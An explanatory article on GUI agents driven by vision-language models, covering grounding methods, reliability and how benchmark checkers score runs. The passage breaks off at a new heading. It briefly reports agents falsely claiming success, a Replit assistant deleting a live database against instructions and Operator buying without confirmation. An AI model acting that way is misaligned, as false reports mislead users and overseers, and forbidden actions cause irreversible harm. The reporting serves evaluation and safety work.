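# How reliably vision-language model agents carry out commands on graphical interfaces, and how their success is measured

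## What does it mean for a model to carry out a command on a screen?

A graphical user interface (GUI) consists of the windows, buttons, menus and text fields through which most people operate a phone or computer. A GUI agent is a program that takes a person's command in ordinary language and clicks, swipes and types in such an interface to carry it out. Present-day GUI agents rely on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model outputs a description of an action, such as a click at a certain point, and ordinary software performs that action on the device.

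Programs operated graphical interfaces long before vision-language models existed. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) traces this history back to tools such as jRapture (2000), which recorded a session with a Java program and replayed it exactly, and Selenium (2004), which tests web pages in different browsers. Such scripts suit fixed routines, but people have to rewrite them when the layout changes. General models that control a mouse and keyboard became available with Anthropic's computer use in 2024, followed in 2025 by OpenAI's Operator and Google's Gemini 2.5 computer use model. *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk* (Wu and Yang, 2026) describes a shift in research interest since then from predicting the next action to executing whole tasks reliably.

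### The agent loop

The login process of a share-trading phone app shows how such an agent works. The example comes from *GUIPilot* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that checks finished apps against their designers' drawings. One screen has a password box, a checkbox for agreeing to the terms and an "Install" button, which does nothing until the user has entered the password and ticked the checkbox.

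An agent gets past this screen by working in a cycle. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the command. The model returns an action, such as a click on the password box. The software performs the click and sends a new screenshot, and the model returns the password to type, which the user supplied beforehand. In two more rounds, the agent ticks the checkbox and presses the button. The phone then shows the next screen, and the model returns a sentence to the user instead of an action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, calls this cycle the "agent loop", and OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for developers who use GPT models.

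Usually the model decides when to stop. Anthropic's sample program repeats the cycle until a response contains no request for an action or a fixed number of rounds has run out. A comment in the code treats a response without a request as meaning that the task is complete. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work on real desktops, the agent returns either an action or one of the control words WAIT, FAIL and DONE at each step. Under either design, the loop can end even if nothing useful has happened on the screen. The limit on rounds keeps an agent from clicking indefinitely and running up the bill for the model.

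### What the agent reads and what it can do

Widgets are the elements of an interface, such as buttons, icons, checkboxes and input boxes. Liu and colleagues describe each widget by five values: the horizontal and vertical position of its top-left corner, its width, its height and its type. They distinguish seven types, of which four respond to the user: text buttons, icon buttons, buttons with both text and icon, and input boxes. The other three types are passages of text, pictures and charts, which do not respond.

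An agent can learn about these widgets from several sources. A screenshot is an image of the screen, with no list of what it contains. For a web page, the browser also keeps a Document Object Model (DOM). Mozilla's *Document Object Model (DOM)* describes this as a logical tree that represents the page in memory and gives programs access to its parts. From the DOM, the browser builds an accessibility tree for screen readers and other assistive technologies. Mozilla's *Accessibility tree* gives the example of a link with the text "Read more", which is also the link's name in the tree. Desktop and phone systems keep comparable trees for their applications. On the login screen, a good tree would list the checkbox and its label, whereas with a screenshot the model has to recognise a small empty square.

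Benchmark designers disagree about which source an agent should get. DSAgentBench combines the screenshot with the tree in its main experiments to make the right target easier to find. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several platforms, uses screenshots alone, because every platform can supply them, while trees vary with the platform and the application and can be incomplete or missing. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined 40 open-source agents and found that 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on structural descriptions such as the DOM, and 27% on both. An agent given a bare screenshot has to point at a widget by its coordinates, while one given a tree or a numbered overlay can use an identifier.

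An agent's action space is the set of actions it may issue. Liu and colleagues allow seven: click, long press, send keys (type), scroll, swipe, drag and drop, and go back. Anthropic's tool offers 17, including several that change nothing on the device, such as taking a screenshot, zooming in on a region to read small print, or waiting for a page to load. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends that the model instead write short programs that operate the interface, so that one answer can contain several clicks, a loop or a condition.

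A "step" is the usual unit for counting what an agent does, but its meaning varies. *ComponentBench* (2026), which runs the same tasks under different observation and action spaces, counts each action as a step for agents that work from screenshots, overlays or trees. For the separate Browser Use framework, however, it counts each model turn as a step. A turn can hold up to four actions, so a budget of 20 steps permits up to 80 actions. Claude can also return a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the software should run in order, stopping at the first failure. Batching saves time, but the model then takes several actions based on one view of the screen. If the first click misses the password box without causing an error, the typed text will miss it too.

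A transition is the move from one screen to the next, and it may take several actions. Liu and colleagues describe one transition in the login example as a sequence of four actions: click the password box, type the password, click the checkbox, and click "Install". Only the click on "Install" opens a new screen. The whole login process has five screens and four transitions.

A task is a whole goal, which Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) define in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* as a pair (*s*₀, *I*), where *s*₀ is the state of the computer at the start and *I* is the instruction. The same instruction from a different starting state is therefore a different task. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that follows, (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*_T), up to the final state. In their model, the agent observes only part of the state, and an action can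 lead to any of several next states. On a phone, for example, the screen does not show whether a distant server has registered the login, and on a slow connection the old screen may still be there after a correct tap.

### Explicit commands and goals

Liu and colleagues used commands such as "Click on the first suggestion" and "expand menu" in their experiments. Each command names the action, so the agent only has to find the place on the screen that the words refer to, which is called grounding. One correct match between words and widget is normally enough to carry out the command.

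The command "Buy 100 shares", which comes from a designer's drawing of a trading app, specifies a result. The app may have no widget with those words on it. The agent has to work out that it must enter a quantity, perhaps accept a price, press a button and confirm the order, in a sequence the app allows. Working out these steps is planning, and each action in the plan then needs its own grounding.

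Either ability can fail without the other. An agent might locate every widget on the login screen correctly but press "Install" first because it missed that the button depends on the checkbox. Another might plan the right sequence but click a few pixels outside the box. Liu and colleagues prepare their model for the planning error by including a worked example in its instructions. In the example, a click on "confirm" changes nothing, which is taken to mean that the password field is still empty, and the corrected sequence of actions follows.

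The distinction depends on the screen as well as the wording. "Press Install" sounds explicit, but on this login screen the agent must first enter a password and tick a box. Many of the requests people make of their phones are probably mixed in this way. They name the last action and leave the earlier ones to common sense.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that an underspecified instruction can have several valid interpretations, and the evaluator may accept only one of them. For example, "Buy 100 shares" does not specify a price limit or, for someone with two accounts, which account to pay from. Planning alone cannot supply this information, so an agent that lacks it has to ask or guess.

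### Where a run can go wrong

A run can fail because the agent misunderstands what is on the screen, chooses a wrong action, or stops as if the job were done when it is not. Shao and colleagues collected examples of all three from open-source agents.

When a user told UI-TARS-desktop, an agent for desktop computers, to send a greeting over WhatsApp, it typed the greeting but failed to send it. The agent keeps a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. The text field was uncovered, but the click on the send button landed on the status window. The screenshot showed the button in the right place but not which window would receive the click. An agent's view of the screen can also be out of date. Another agent, cua, reported that a key press had succeeded before the operating system had finished redrawing the screen, so the next observation still reflected the old state.

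Models can make quite basic mistakes when choosing an action. AppAgent, which operates phones, issued a tap on element 70 of a screen where the software had detected only 66 elements. Surf, which operates a virtual desktop, sent commands to a terminal window that it had not yet opened. The software between the model and the screen can also turn a correct choice into the wrong action. In the agent autoMate, for example, a request to scroll by 200 pixels became a scroll of 500.

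An agent can also stop too early. The agent gemini-browser, for example, reported that it had saved a file when it had written none. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the results, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after each step. OpenAI likewise advises developers to check what happened in the application instead of relying on the model's final answer. This failure is arguably the worst of the three for the user, because a false report of success, unlike a crash, gives no sign that something needs to be redone.

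### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can do it, and reliable if it does it every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues treat capability as the chance that a single run succeeds and reliability as the chance that several runs of the same task all succeed. These two chances can differ widely. Someone who uses an agent to pay a monthly bill needs it to succeed every month, even if it has already shown that it can do the task.

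An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks or spread across all of them. One agent might always carry out nine of a person's ten daily commands and always fail at the tenth, while another carries out each of the ten commands nine times out of ten. Their averages are equal, but the first agent's owner soon learns to do one job by hand, while the second agent's owner has to watch every run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they criticize ranking agents by average success alone. They treat reliability as independent of capability, so a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits. A script that performs one routine on a page that never changes would be an example.

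Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means behaving the same way in repeated runs under the same conditions. Robustness means coping with changed conditions, including new wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. Safety, which they define narrowly, concerns how much damage a failure does.

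Damage matters because some actions on a screen cannot be undone. Among the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A simple success rate counts a deleted database the same as a misplaced click that opens the wrong menu and wastes a few seconds. Retrying can also cause harm, because an agent that has placed an order but concludes from an outdated screenshot that the order failed may place it twice.

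OpenAI advises that the agent do as much safe work as it can, then ask the user immediately before a risky action, such as deleting data, sending a message in the user's name or confirming a payment. It says the user should take over for the final step of changing a password. Anthropic warns that a batch of actions can complete a multistep task within one turn, so an application that asks a person to confirm consequential actions should do so before each action runs.

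## How does the model find the widget and turn the command into an action?

To tap a phone screen, an agent needs a position, which a command such as "agree to the terms" does not give. Agents find the position in four main ways. A separate detector can draw numbered boxes around the widgets, and the VLM then picks a number. The VLM can also write the coordinates itself. If an accessibility tree or DOM is available, the VLM can choose an element from it. Some research models score every region of the image and click in the one with the highest score.

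Shao and colleagues sorted 40 open-source agents by the main method each used at the start of 2026. In 15 of them, the VLM turns the screenshot directly into coordinates. Another 6 add a detector, a separate grounding module or optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the text in an image. A further 9 rely on accessibility trees or similar structures, and the other 10 use the DOM, other browser data or a method built for one kind of task. The DOM's popularity is unsurprising, since 16 of the 40 are web agents. The classification has no separate category for region scoring.

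### Answering with a number

Numbered-widget prompting comes from *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023), by Jianwei Yang and colleagues. They marked the regions of an image so that a model could refer to each one by its mark.

The method made up for the weakness of models at the time in giving click positions. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with screenshots of professional software. GPT-4o was right on 0.8% of the examples when it had to give the click position itself, and on 39.5% with the help of OmniParser V2, which detects the elements of a screen for the model.

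Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and their system GUIPilot illustrates each step from command to tap. It first detects widgets with YOLOv8, a general object-detection model that they trained on about 970 screens from public apps. For each widget, YOLOv8 returns a box and one of the seven widget types.

The software then draws the boxes and their numbers on the screenshot, but only for widgets that respond to the user, because the rest could distract the model. The detector has no checkbox type, so the checkbox on the login screen would get a number only if the detector classed it as something else, most likely an icon button.

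Next, the software assembles the prompt. The fixed part states the objective, lists the seven permitted actions and gives the worked example of the empty password field in words only, to keep the prompt short. The rest, which changes each time, is the numbered screenshot and the command, such as "Buy 100 shares and proceed".

The list of actions also specifies what the model must supply with each one. A click or long press takes a widget number, drag and drop takes two widget numbers, and a swipe takes a widget number and a direction. A scroll takes a direction and a distance in pixels, and it moves the whole screen unless the model names a widget. Typing takes only the text, so the model has to click the input box first. Going back takes no input.

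For the command "trigger the submit button", the model looks for that button in the screenshot, reads the number on it and returns `click(widget_1)`. The format is strict because a program has to read the output. Without that format, a VLM might answer that the user should press the blue button near the bottom, which is correct but which the program can't use.

The software now looks up widget 1 in the detector's list and finds its box (*x*, *y*, *w*, *h*), where *x* and *y* give the top-left corner. Liu and colleagues do not specify where in the box the tap lands, but the centre is the usual choice:

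(*x* + *w*/2, *y* + *h*/2)

If the button is 840 pixels wide and 130 pixels high, with its top-left corner at (120, 1,500), the tap goes to its center at (540, 1,565). UiAutomator, an Android automation tool, performs the tap on the phone as if a finger had touched that point.

The VLM never handles coordinates in this process. The detector's box doesn't have to be exact, since a box ten pixels off still puts the tap well inside a button of that size. With this pipeline, GPT-4o carried out 90 of 100 commands on the first trial, although it could hardly point at anything in professional software without help.

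### Writing the coordinates

A VLM that writes coordinates works from the plain screenshot and the command, without a detector. It returns two numbers, such as (700, 400), and the software clicks at that point.

However, the model and the screen may use different scales. Providers limit the size of the images their models process and shrink anything larger. If a screenshot of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels reaches the model at 1,920 × 1,080, the software has to double both coordinates of each click, so (700, 400) becomes (1,400, 800) on the screen. If the developer forgets this step, every click lands too far up and to the left.

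Models also differ in which format they handle best for giving a position on the screen. They may write it in pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, as fractions between 0 and 1, or as part of a tool call, a structured request that the software executes. Fu and colleagues tested all four formats on 100 examples from ScreenSpot-Pro and found that a single model's accuracy could differ by 30 to 50 percentage points between formats. The gap was even larger for GPT-6-Luna, which hit 82% of the targets when it wrote pixels and 3% when it used a tool call.

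A low score can therefore mean that the testers prompted the model in the wrong format. In *GroundAnything*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 25.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro for Kimi-K3, a very large model, but they were not certain that their prompt suited it.

GroundAnything, a much smaller model with four billion parameters, represents each position along an axis with one of 1,000 special symbols instead of ordinary digits. In tests, these symbols raised average accuracy by 5.7 points for the main version of the model and by 1.4 points for a slower version that writes its answer one symbol at a time. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, neighbouring positions are almost four pixels apart, which is precise enough for a button but rather coarse for a slider handle a few pixels across.

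### Small targets and zooming

Small targets are hard for a model to hit even when its output is in the right format. The vision part of a VLM divides the image into square patches and turns each patch into one visual token, the unit that the rest of the model works with. An icon smaller than a patch is therefore encoded together with its surroundings.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, accepts images of about 1.8 megapixels and divides them into patches 42 pixels wide. A screenshot from a 4K monitor has 8.3 megapixels, so it shrinks to less than half its original width. An icon 23 pixels across then measures about 11 pixels, about a quarter of a patch's width.

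Across eight models, Fu and colleagues found that direct clicks hit 7% of targets smaller than half a patch and about 60% of targets at least a patch in size. One hard case is the "Chip planner" icon, which is 23 pixels wide. GPT-6.1-Sol received the screenshot at full resolution, in patches 32 pixels wide, and missed the icon all three times. When Fu and colleagues enlarged the screenshot by half, which made the icon slightly wider than a patch, the model hit it all three times.

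Models often recognize a target but fail to click on it accurately. GLM-5.3-Flash clicked correctly on 19 of the 100 examples. When Fu and colleagues showed it up to eight numbered close-ups, one of which always contained the target, it chose the right number in 85 cases. The comparison favors the numbered close-ups, because a real detector doesn't guarantee that the target is among the candidates. Still, it explains why numbering helped earlier models so much, and why enlarging the image might help current ones.

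GUI-Lens lets the model zoom in on the target in steps. First, OCR reads the text on the screen and a detector finds icons and other components. The software adds a list of these and their screen positions to the prompt. The model then uses the full screenshot to propose either a smaller region to look at or a point to click. The software marks the proposal on the image and asks the same model whether it fits the instruction. If the model accepts a region, the software crops and enlarges it for the next round. If the model rejects the proposal, the search starts again from the full screen. The system allows up to eight crops, but with GPT-5.5 about 95% of searches ended within four.

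The software finally has to convert the click back to a position on the screen. If the crop runs from *x*₀ to *x*₁ and the model sees it at a width of *W* pixels, a click at *u* in the crop corresponds to

*x* = *x*₀ + *u*(*x*₁ − *x*₀)/*W*

and the same calculation gives the vertical position. Take a crop that starts at *x*₀ = 2,400, is 480 pixels wide and appears to the model at 1,920 pixels. A click in the middle, at *u* = 960, is a click at 2,640 on the screen. The enlargement also makes the model's errors smaller, because a miss by 20 pixels in the close-up is a miss by only 5 on the screen.

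On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Lens raised GPT-5.5's score from 74.8% to 87.9% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 57.4% to 82.3%. Gemma-4-31B, which processes each screenshot at only about 0.65 megapixels, gained the most, rising from 7.5% to 69.5%. Cropping accounted for most of the improvement. On a sample of 300 examples, GPT-5.5 lost 10.4 points without cropping and 1.7 points without the check on each proposal.

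Models that already point well may gain nothing from zooming in with GUI-Lens. GPT-6.1-Sol hit 96 of 100 targets with a direct click and 95 with GUI-Lens. Zooming helped it hit two small targets it had missed, but made it miss three it had hit. In those three cases, the model made its final choice in the close-up without its reasoning from earlier rounds, and it picked a similar item, such as an original file instead of the copy.

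Zooming can also go wrong at the start, if the model's first guess is in the wrong part of the screen. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MHVF*, reduce this risk by following several guesses at once. The model gives its preferred position and then eight more, which it samples with some randomness. The software groups guesses that lie close together, keeps up to four groups and enlarges the area around each. In every close-up, the model locates the target again. The software draws a red ring around the new position and asks the model whether the circled element is the one in the instruction. The candidate's score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

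*m* = log *P*(Yes) − log *P*(No)

The software then reopens the area with the best score and repeats the process there, with six guesses and up to three groups. It clicks on the highest-scoring candidate across both rounds. In one example, the instruction was to select the comparison checkbox for a storage table in an online shop. UI-Venus-Ground-7B, a model trained for grounding, clicked on the product picture on its own but found the checkbox with MHVF.

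On ScreenSpot-Pro, MHVF raised the same model's accuracy from 50.3% to 66.6%, and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 23.6% to 53.6%. Across three tests and five models, accuracy rose by almost 15 points for targets smaller than one visual token but fell by 2.3 points for targets of at least four tokens. One of the five models, GTA1-7B, got slightly worse on both web tests.

The search takes a lot of computation, since one click can require up to 29 outputs from the model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, UI-Venus-Ground-7B processed about 36,000 visual tokens per example. A simpler method that zooms in once processed 6,300 but scored 7 points lower. The search can also find the target and then choose something else. On Mind2Web, a web-page test, the candidates included a correct one in 84.2% of cases, but the final click was correct in 80.0%.

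### Choosing an element from a tree

When an agent uses the accessibility tree or the DOM, its software extracts the elements that respond to the user and lists them as text. Each line might contain an identifier, a role and a name, such as "12, checkbox, I agree to the terms". The model chooses an element from the list, without needing an image, and returns its identifier and an action. Instead of a number, some web agents use an XPath, an expression that describes where an element sits in the page's structure.

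The software can then have the browser or operating system activate the element, or look up the element's bounding box and click on its centre. The box comes from the system that drew the element, so a tiny checkbox is as easy to hit as a large button, and the size of the screenshot doesn't matter.

The quality of the tree limits how well an agent can find and use widgets. If a developer gave an icon button no label, the tree may list it as a button without a name. A map or a drawing program may draw its whole interface on a canvas, which the DOM represents as a single element. The tree can also include an element that another one covers on the screen.

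Shao and colleagues found that their agents tended to fail at different steps depending on their input. Agents that used only screenshots failed more often at observing the screen or executing an action. Agents that used only structural data failed more often at planning the next step, because they treated a new snapshot of the DOM as evidence of progress. The DOM can change for many reasons unrelated to the task, such as a new advertisement.

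### Scoring regions of the image

A model that writes coordinates has to express a place in an image as a string of symbols. Region scoring skips this translation. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding*, add a small network to a VLM for this purpose. It compares the model's internal state, which reflects the command, with every visual token of the screenshot and turns the results into probabilities:

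*s* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)

Here *Q* represents the internal state, *K* the visual tokens and *d* the length of the vectors that describe them. The softmax function makes all the probabilities positive and their sum equal to 1. The software finds the token with the highest probability and takes a weighted average of its centre and those of the tokens next to it. This average is the click position, so it can lie between the centres of two patches.

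Their model, ReLaViS, takes four such steps for each click. After a step, it blends the visual tokens in proportion to their probabilities and uses the blend as input for the next. Wu and colleagues trained it to start with the whole interface, move to a group of neighbouring elements and end at the target. The search resembles zooming but happens within a single run of the model, without encoding a new image.

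Three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all trained on the same 100,000 examples, had different average results over five tests. The version that wrote coordinates reached 61.6%, the version that scored regions once reached 65.3%, and ReLaViS reached 68.1%. Because the starting model and the data were the same, this is fairly good evidence that scoring regions works better than writing coordinates for a model of that size.

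ReLaViS, which scores regions, reached 56.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while GPT-5.5 reached 74.8% by writing coordinates. A model's size and training therefore probably matter more than the form of its answer, and the ReLaViS result doesn't show that region scoring is better for agents in general. ReLaViS also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models don't have.

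### How accurate is grounding now?

Recent comparisons often use three tests that pair screenshots with instructions. An answer is correct if the click falls inside the target's area.

ScreenSpot-v2 covers phone, desktop and web screens, with text and icons as targets. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 examples from operating systems and from software for engineering design, programming, creative work, science and office work. Its screens are larger and more crowded than those in ScreenSpot-v2. OSWorld-G uses desktop screenshots and includes fine manipulation, such as grabbing the handle of a slider. In 54 of its examples, the target is not on the screen and the model should refuse to click.

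| System | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 93.2% | 86.7% | Yu and colleagues |
| GroundAnything | 95.6% | 76.0% | 81.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5 | 96.8% | 87.9% | – | Fu and colleagues |
| GUI-Lens with GLM-5.3-Flash | – | 77.5% | 85.3% | Fu and colleagues |

ScreenSpot-v2 no longer separates the leading systems very well. Open models trained for interfaces score from 93.3% (Holo1.5-7B) to 95.6% (GroundAnything).

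The scores on ScreenSpot-Pro are further apart and have risen quickly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 92.7% for the new model without tools, close to the 93.2% that Yu and colleagues measured. It also lists 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 needed repeated cropping to reach 87.9%, which GPT-6 Astra now exceeds with a direct click.

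The figures for OSWorld-G are harder to compare because Fu and colleagues left out the 54 examples without a target. Accuracy also varies with the kind of widget. With GUI-Lens, GPT-5.5 found 94.2% of the text targets on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 77.8% of the icons. An agent will therefore probably do worse than its average score in a program full of unlabelled toolbar icons.

### What each method can fail to see

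The methods could miss the checkbox on the login screen for different reasons. If the detector draws no box around the checkbox, it has no number and the VLM cannot choose it, even if it is clearly visible in the screenshot. A model that writes coordinates can click anywhere, but on a large screen the checkbox may be too small for it to click accurately. Region scoring depends on the same patches and has the same difficulty with small targets. A tree gives the exact position of even the smallest checkbox if the app's developers made it visible to assistive technologies.

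The methods also give the agent different information about hidden widgets. A tree may include a button further down the page, which a screenshot cannot show until the agent scrolls. But the tree may also list a button covered by a pop-up as if nothing were in front of it, while a screenshot clearly shows the pop-up.

If the model returns a number or an identifier that is not on the list, as AppAgent did with element 70, the software can reject the answer. But any coordinates within the screen are a valid click, so the software can't detect a wrong location in the same way.

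Developers can combine the methods to cover some of these gaps. In GUI-Lens, the model's final answer can be an item from the list of detected text and components or any position in the image. If the detector misses the target, the model loses a hint but can still click on it. These hints help some models more than others. Without them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 14 points on the sample of 300 examples, while GPT-5.5 lost one point, which could be due to chance.

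## How is a single run judged a success?

On a login screen, an agent might click the words "I agree to the terms" instead of the small checkbox beside them. In many apps, that click ticks the box. Whether the run counts as a success then depends on the checker, which is the program, model or person that judges the run. A checker that tests whether the click landed inside the checkbox records a miss, while one that reads the state of the checkbox records a success.

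All six common kinds of checker can accept a failed run, which is a false success, or reject a successful one, which is a false failure.

| Checker | What it examines | What it may wrongly accept | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated box | The position of one click | A click on a part of the box that does nothing | A click elsewhere with the same effect |
| Recorded path | Each action, against a recording | Actions that would fail on a live device | A different route to the same goal |
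| Program | Files, records or pages at the end | Errors and damage it does not look for | A valid result in an unexpected form |
| Model | Screenshots and the record of actions | An unfinished run that ends with a claim of success | A success with little visible evidence |
| Human reviewer | The same record, or the live system | A small failure in a long run | A reasonable reading of a vague instruction |
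| The agent's own claim | The agent's view of its work | Work that the agent only believes it finished | Finished work that the agent does not recognize |

### A click inside a box

Grounding tests such as ScreenSpot-v2 accept only clicks inside one annotated box, but interfaces often offer the same action in several places. In an online shop, for example, a product's picture and name usually open the same page. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, therefore grade a click by what it does.

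They write *o*(*s*, *p*) for the outcome of clicking point *p* when the interface is in state *s*. The target outcome *o*_b is the most common effect of clicks inside the annotated box *b*, leaving out clicks that do nothing. A click is outcome-correct if

*o*(*s*, *p*) = *o*_b

wherever on the screen *p* lies.

To measure outcomes, Yuan and colleagues built a probe, a program that clicks in a real browser. At each point, the probe moves the pointer into place, records the page, clicks, waits for the page to settle and records it again. It then checks for effects in a fixed order: a move to another page, a new window, a request that would change data on the server, a dialog, and a visible change on the page. If it finds none of these, the click counts as having no effect. The probe blocks page loads and data-changing requests so that every click starts from the same state.

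Yuan and colleagues ran the probe on Gitea, a web application that hosts program code, and Oscar, an online shop. The probe covered 94 pages of Gitea with roughly 1,000 clicks apiece, and it clicked roughly 700 times per page on Oscar. For 17.7% of the working targets on Gitea and 31.2% on Oscar, the box did not match the area that produced the outcome, usually because clicking another element had the same effect.

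They then executed the clicks of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Of the clicks that missed the box, about one in five on Gitea (17.6% to 20.5%, depending on the model) and one in three on Oscar (29.7% to 38.1%) still carried out the instruction. Counting these clicks as correct raised each model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

The wording of the instructions could have inflated these shares, because a command such as "Click the link '1.25.0'" fits every link with that text equally well. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the commands as tasks, such as "Go to the admin configuration page". The shares were then 14.3% on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar, so the effect does not depend on the wording. The probe sometimes makes mistakes. For example, it treated three "Delete" links as equivalent because they opened the same confirmation dialog,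 although each would have deleted something different. In a check of 30 mismatches between box and outcome, 28 were genuine.

ScreenSpot-v2 consists of screenshots, so clicks cannot be executed. Yuan and colleagues instead inspected 360 missed clicks from 11 models without knowing which model had made them. They judged 6.4% to be outcome-correct overall, but 14.4% on web pages and only about 1% on phone and desktop screens, where a widget usually has a single clickable area. The share was 20.6% for misses by the three larger models and 2.9% for misses by the small ones alone. Better models therefore seem to have a larger share of misses that are actually correct clicks. This may also apply to GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the 11 models and misses only 2.1% of the boxes in ScreenSpot-v2.

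The correction adds 0.2 to 1.8 points to a model's score on ScreenSpot-v2, which is large compared with the usual gap between models. In 58 published comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier one of its size, the median gap was 1.15 points, and the new model was ahead in only 38. The correction can change a ranking only if it raises the models' scores by different amounts, as it did when GTA1-7B's gap to UI-Venus-1.5-8B shrank from 2.9 to 1.7 points. Three pairs of models swapped places, but all three differences were within the margin of error. Retraining the same model with a different random seed also moved its score by up to 2.6 points. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, though a five-point lead is still meaningful.

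### A recorded path

Some tests of whole tasks compare the agent's actions with a recording of a person completing the same task. The agent receives the saved screenshots one by one and never operates a device. If the person found a song through the search box and the agent goes through a playlist instead, the checker counts an error. *SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high score on such a test may only show that the agent shares the annotators' preferences.

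The benchmark by Xu and colleagues allows several routes through a task. It links a large collection of screens from 49 phone apps by the actions that lead from one to the next, and it merges equivalent screens, such as the results of the same search in two browsers. The agent can move freely through this network. The checker looks for the details in the instruction, called slots, on the pages where the agent has to choose them. An order for a MacBook Pro M4 with 16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage in Midnight has three slots: the model, the memory and storage, and the color. An agent that gets two of them right scores higher than one that gets none, whereas a check of only the last page would fail both.

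Even this network cannot contain everything a person might sensibly do. For example, the benchmark treats any search outside a prepared list of queries as invalid. GUIPilot compares the screen the agent reaches with the designer's drawing instead of relying on recorded actions.

### A program that inspects the result

Benchmarks such as OSWorld, which uses desktop applications, and WebArena, which uses copies of common kinds of website, run a program to check the result after the agent stops. The program may open a file, query a database or compare the agent's answer with a stored one. The agent can reach the result by any sequence of actions, but whoever writes the program has to foresee every acceptable result.

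Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined how often this goes wrong. They took 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts. These included all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

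Of 150 runs that the checker marked as failures, the agent had really failed in 122. In 16 (10.7%) it had succeeded and the checker was wrong, in 7 (4.7%) the task itself was broken, and in 5 the evidence was unclear. Counting checker errors and broken tasks together, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

WebArena's checker, for example, rejected an answer that correctly listed five book recommendations. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web, one agent looking for a place to eat ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block programs. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among the 24 runs from WorkArena, whose checkers read specific fields in a business database. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks,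 however.

A second audit supports the estimate of checker errors. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks in four configurations and had people review every recorded failure. The reviewers reclassified 9 to 14 failures per configuration as successes. These were 8% to 11% of the recorded failures, close to the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found. The corrections raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 points, with the largest taking it from 26.1% to 34.6%.

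Both audits covered only recorded failures, so they could raise an agent's score but not lower it. For example, if an agent has 60 recorded successes in 100 tasks, and one in ten of its 40 recorded failures was actually a success, its corrected score is 64. If one in ten of its recorded successes was also actually a failure, the corrected score is 58.

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, show that checking programs can miss serious errors. The researchers work at Scale AI, which builds such programs. They used coding models to write 603 checkers for office tasks, all of which gave full marks to the correct reference answer. In 38 tasks, they changed the most important number in the finished document. None of the 38 checkers failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by between 0.4% and 10.7%. Because the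 researchers introduced the errors deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents get credit for wrong work. It does show that the usual test of a checker, whether it accepts a correct answer, doesn't establish that it can catch a serious error.

Checkers can also go out of date. ddkang's blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes an OSWorld checker that looked for a label in a web page's code and rejected correct runs after the label disappeared from the site. Epoch AI, a research group, found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks. Some checkers were too strict and others too lax.

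The successor benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 much longer tasks, with an average of 27 checkpoints each. Each checkpoint inspects part of the final state. Before release, its designers looked for cases where the scoring would credit wrong results or reject correct ones. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the program checks only the places along the way, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. Model judges determine 11.5% of the total score, on questions such as whether an email suits its context.

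### Models and people as judges

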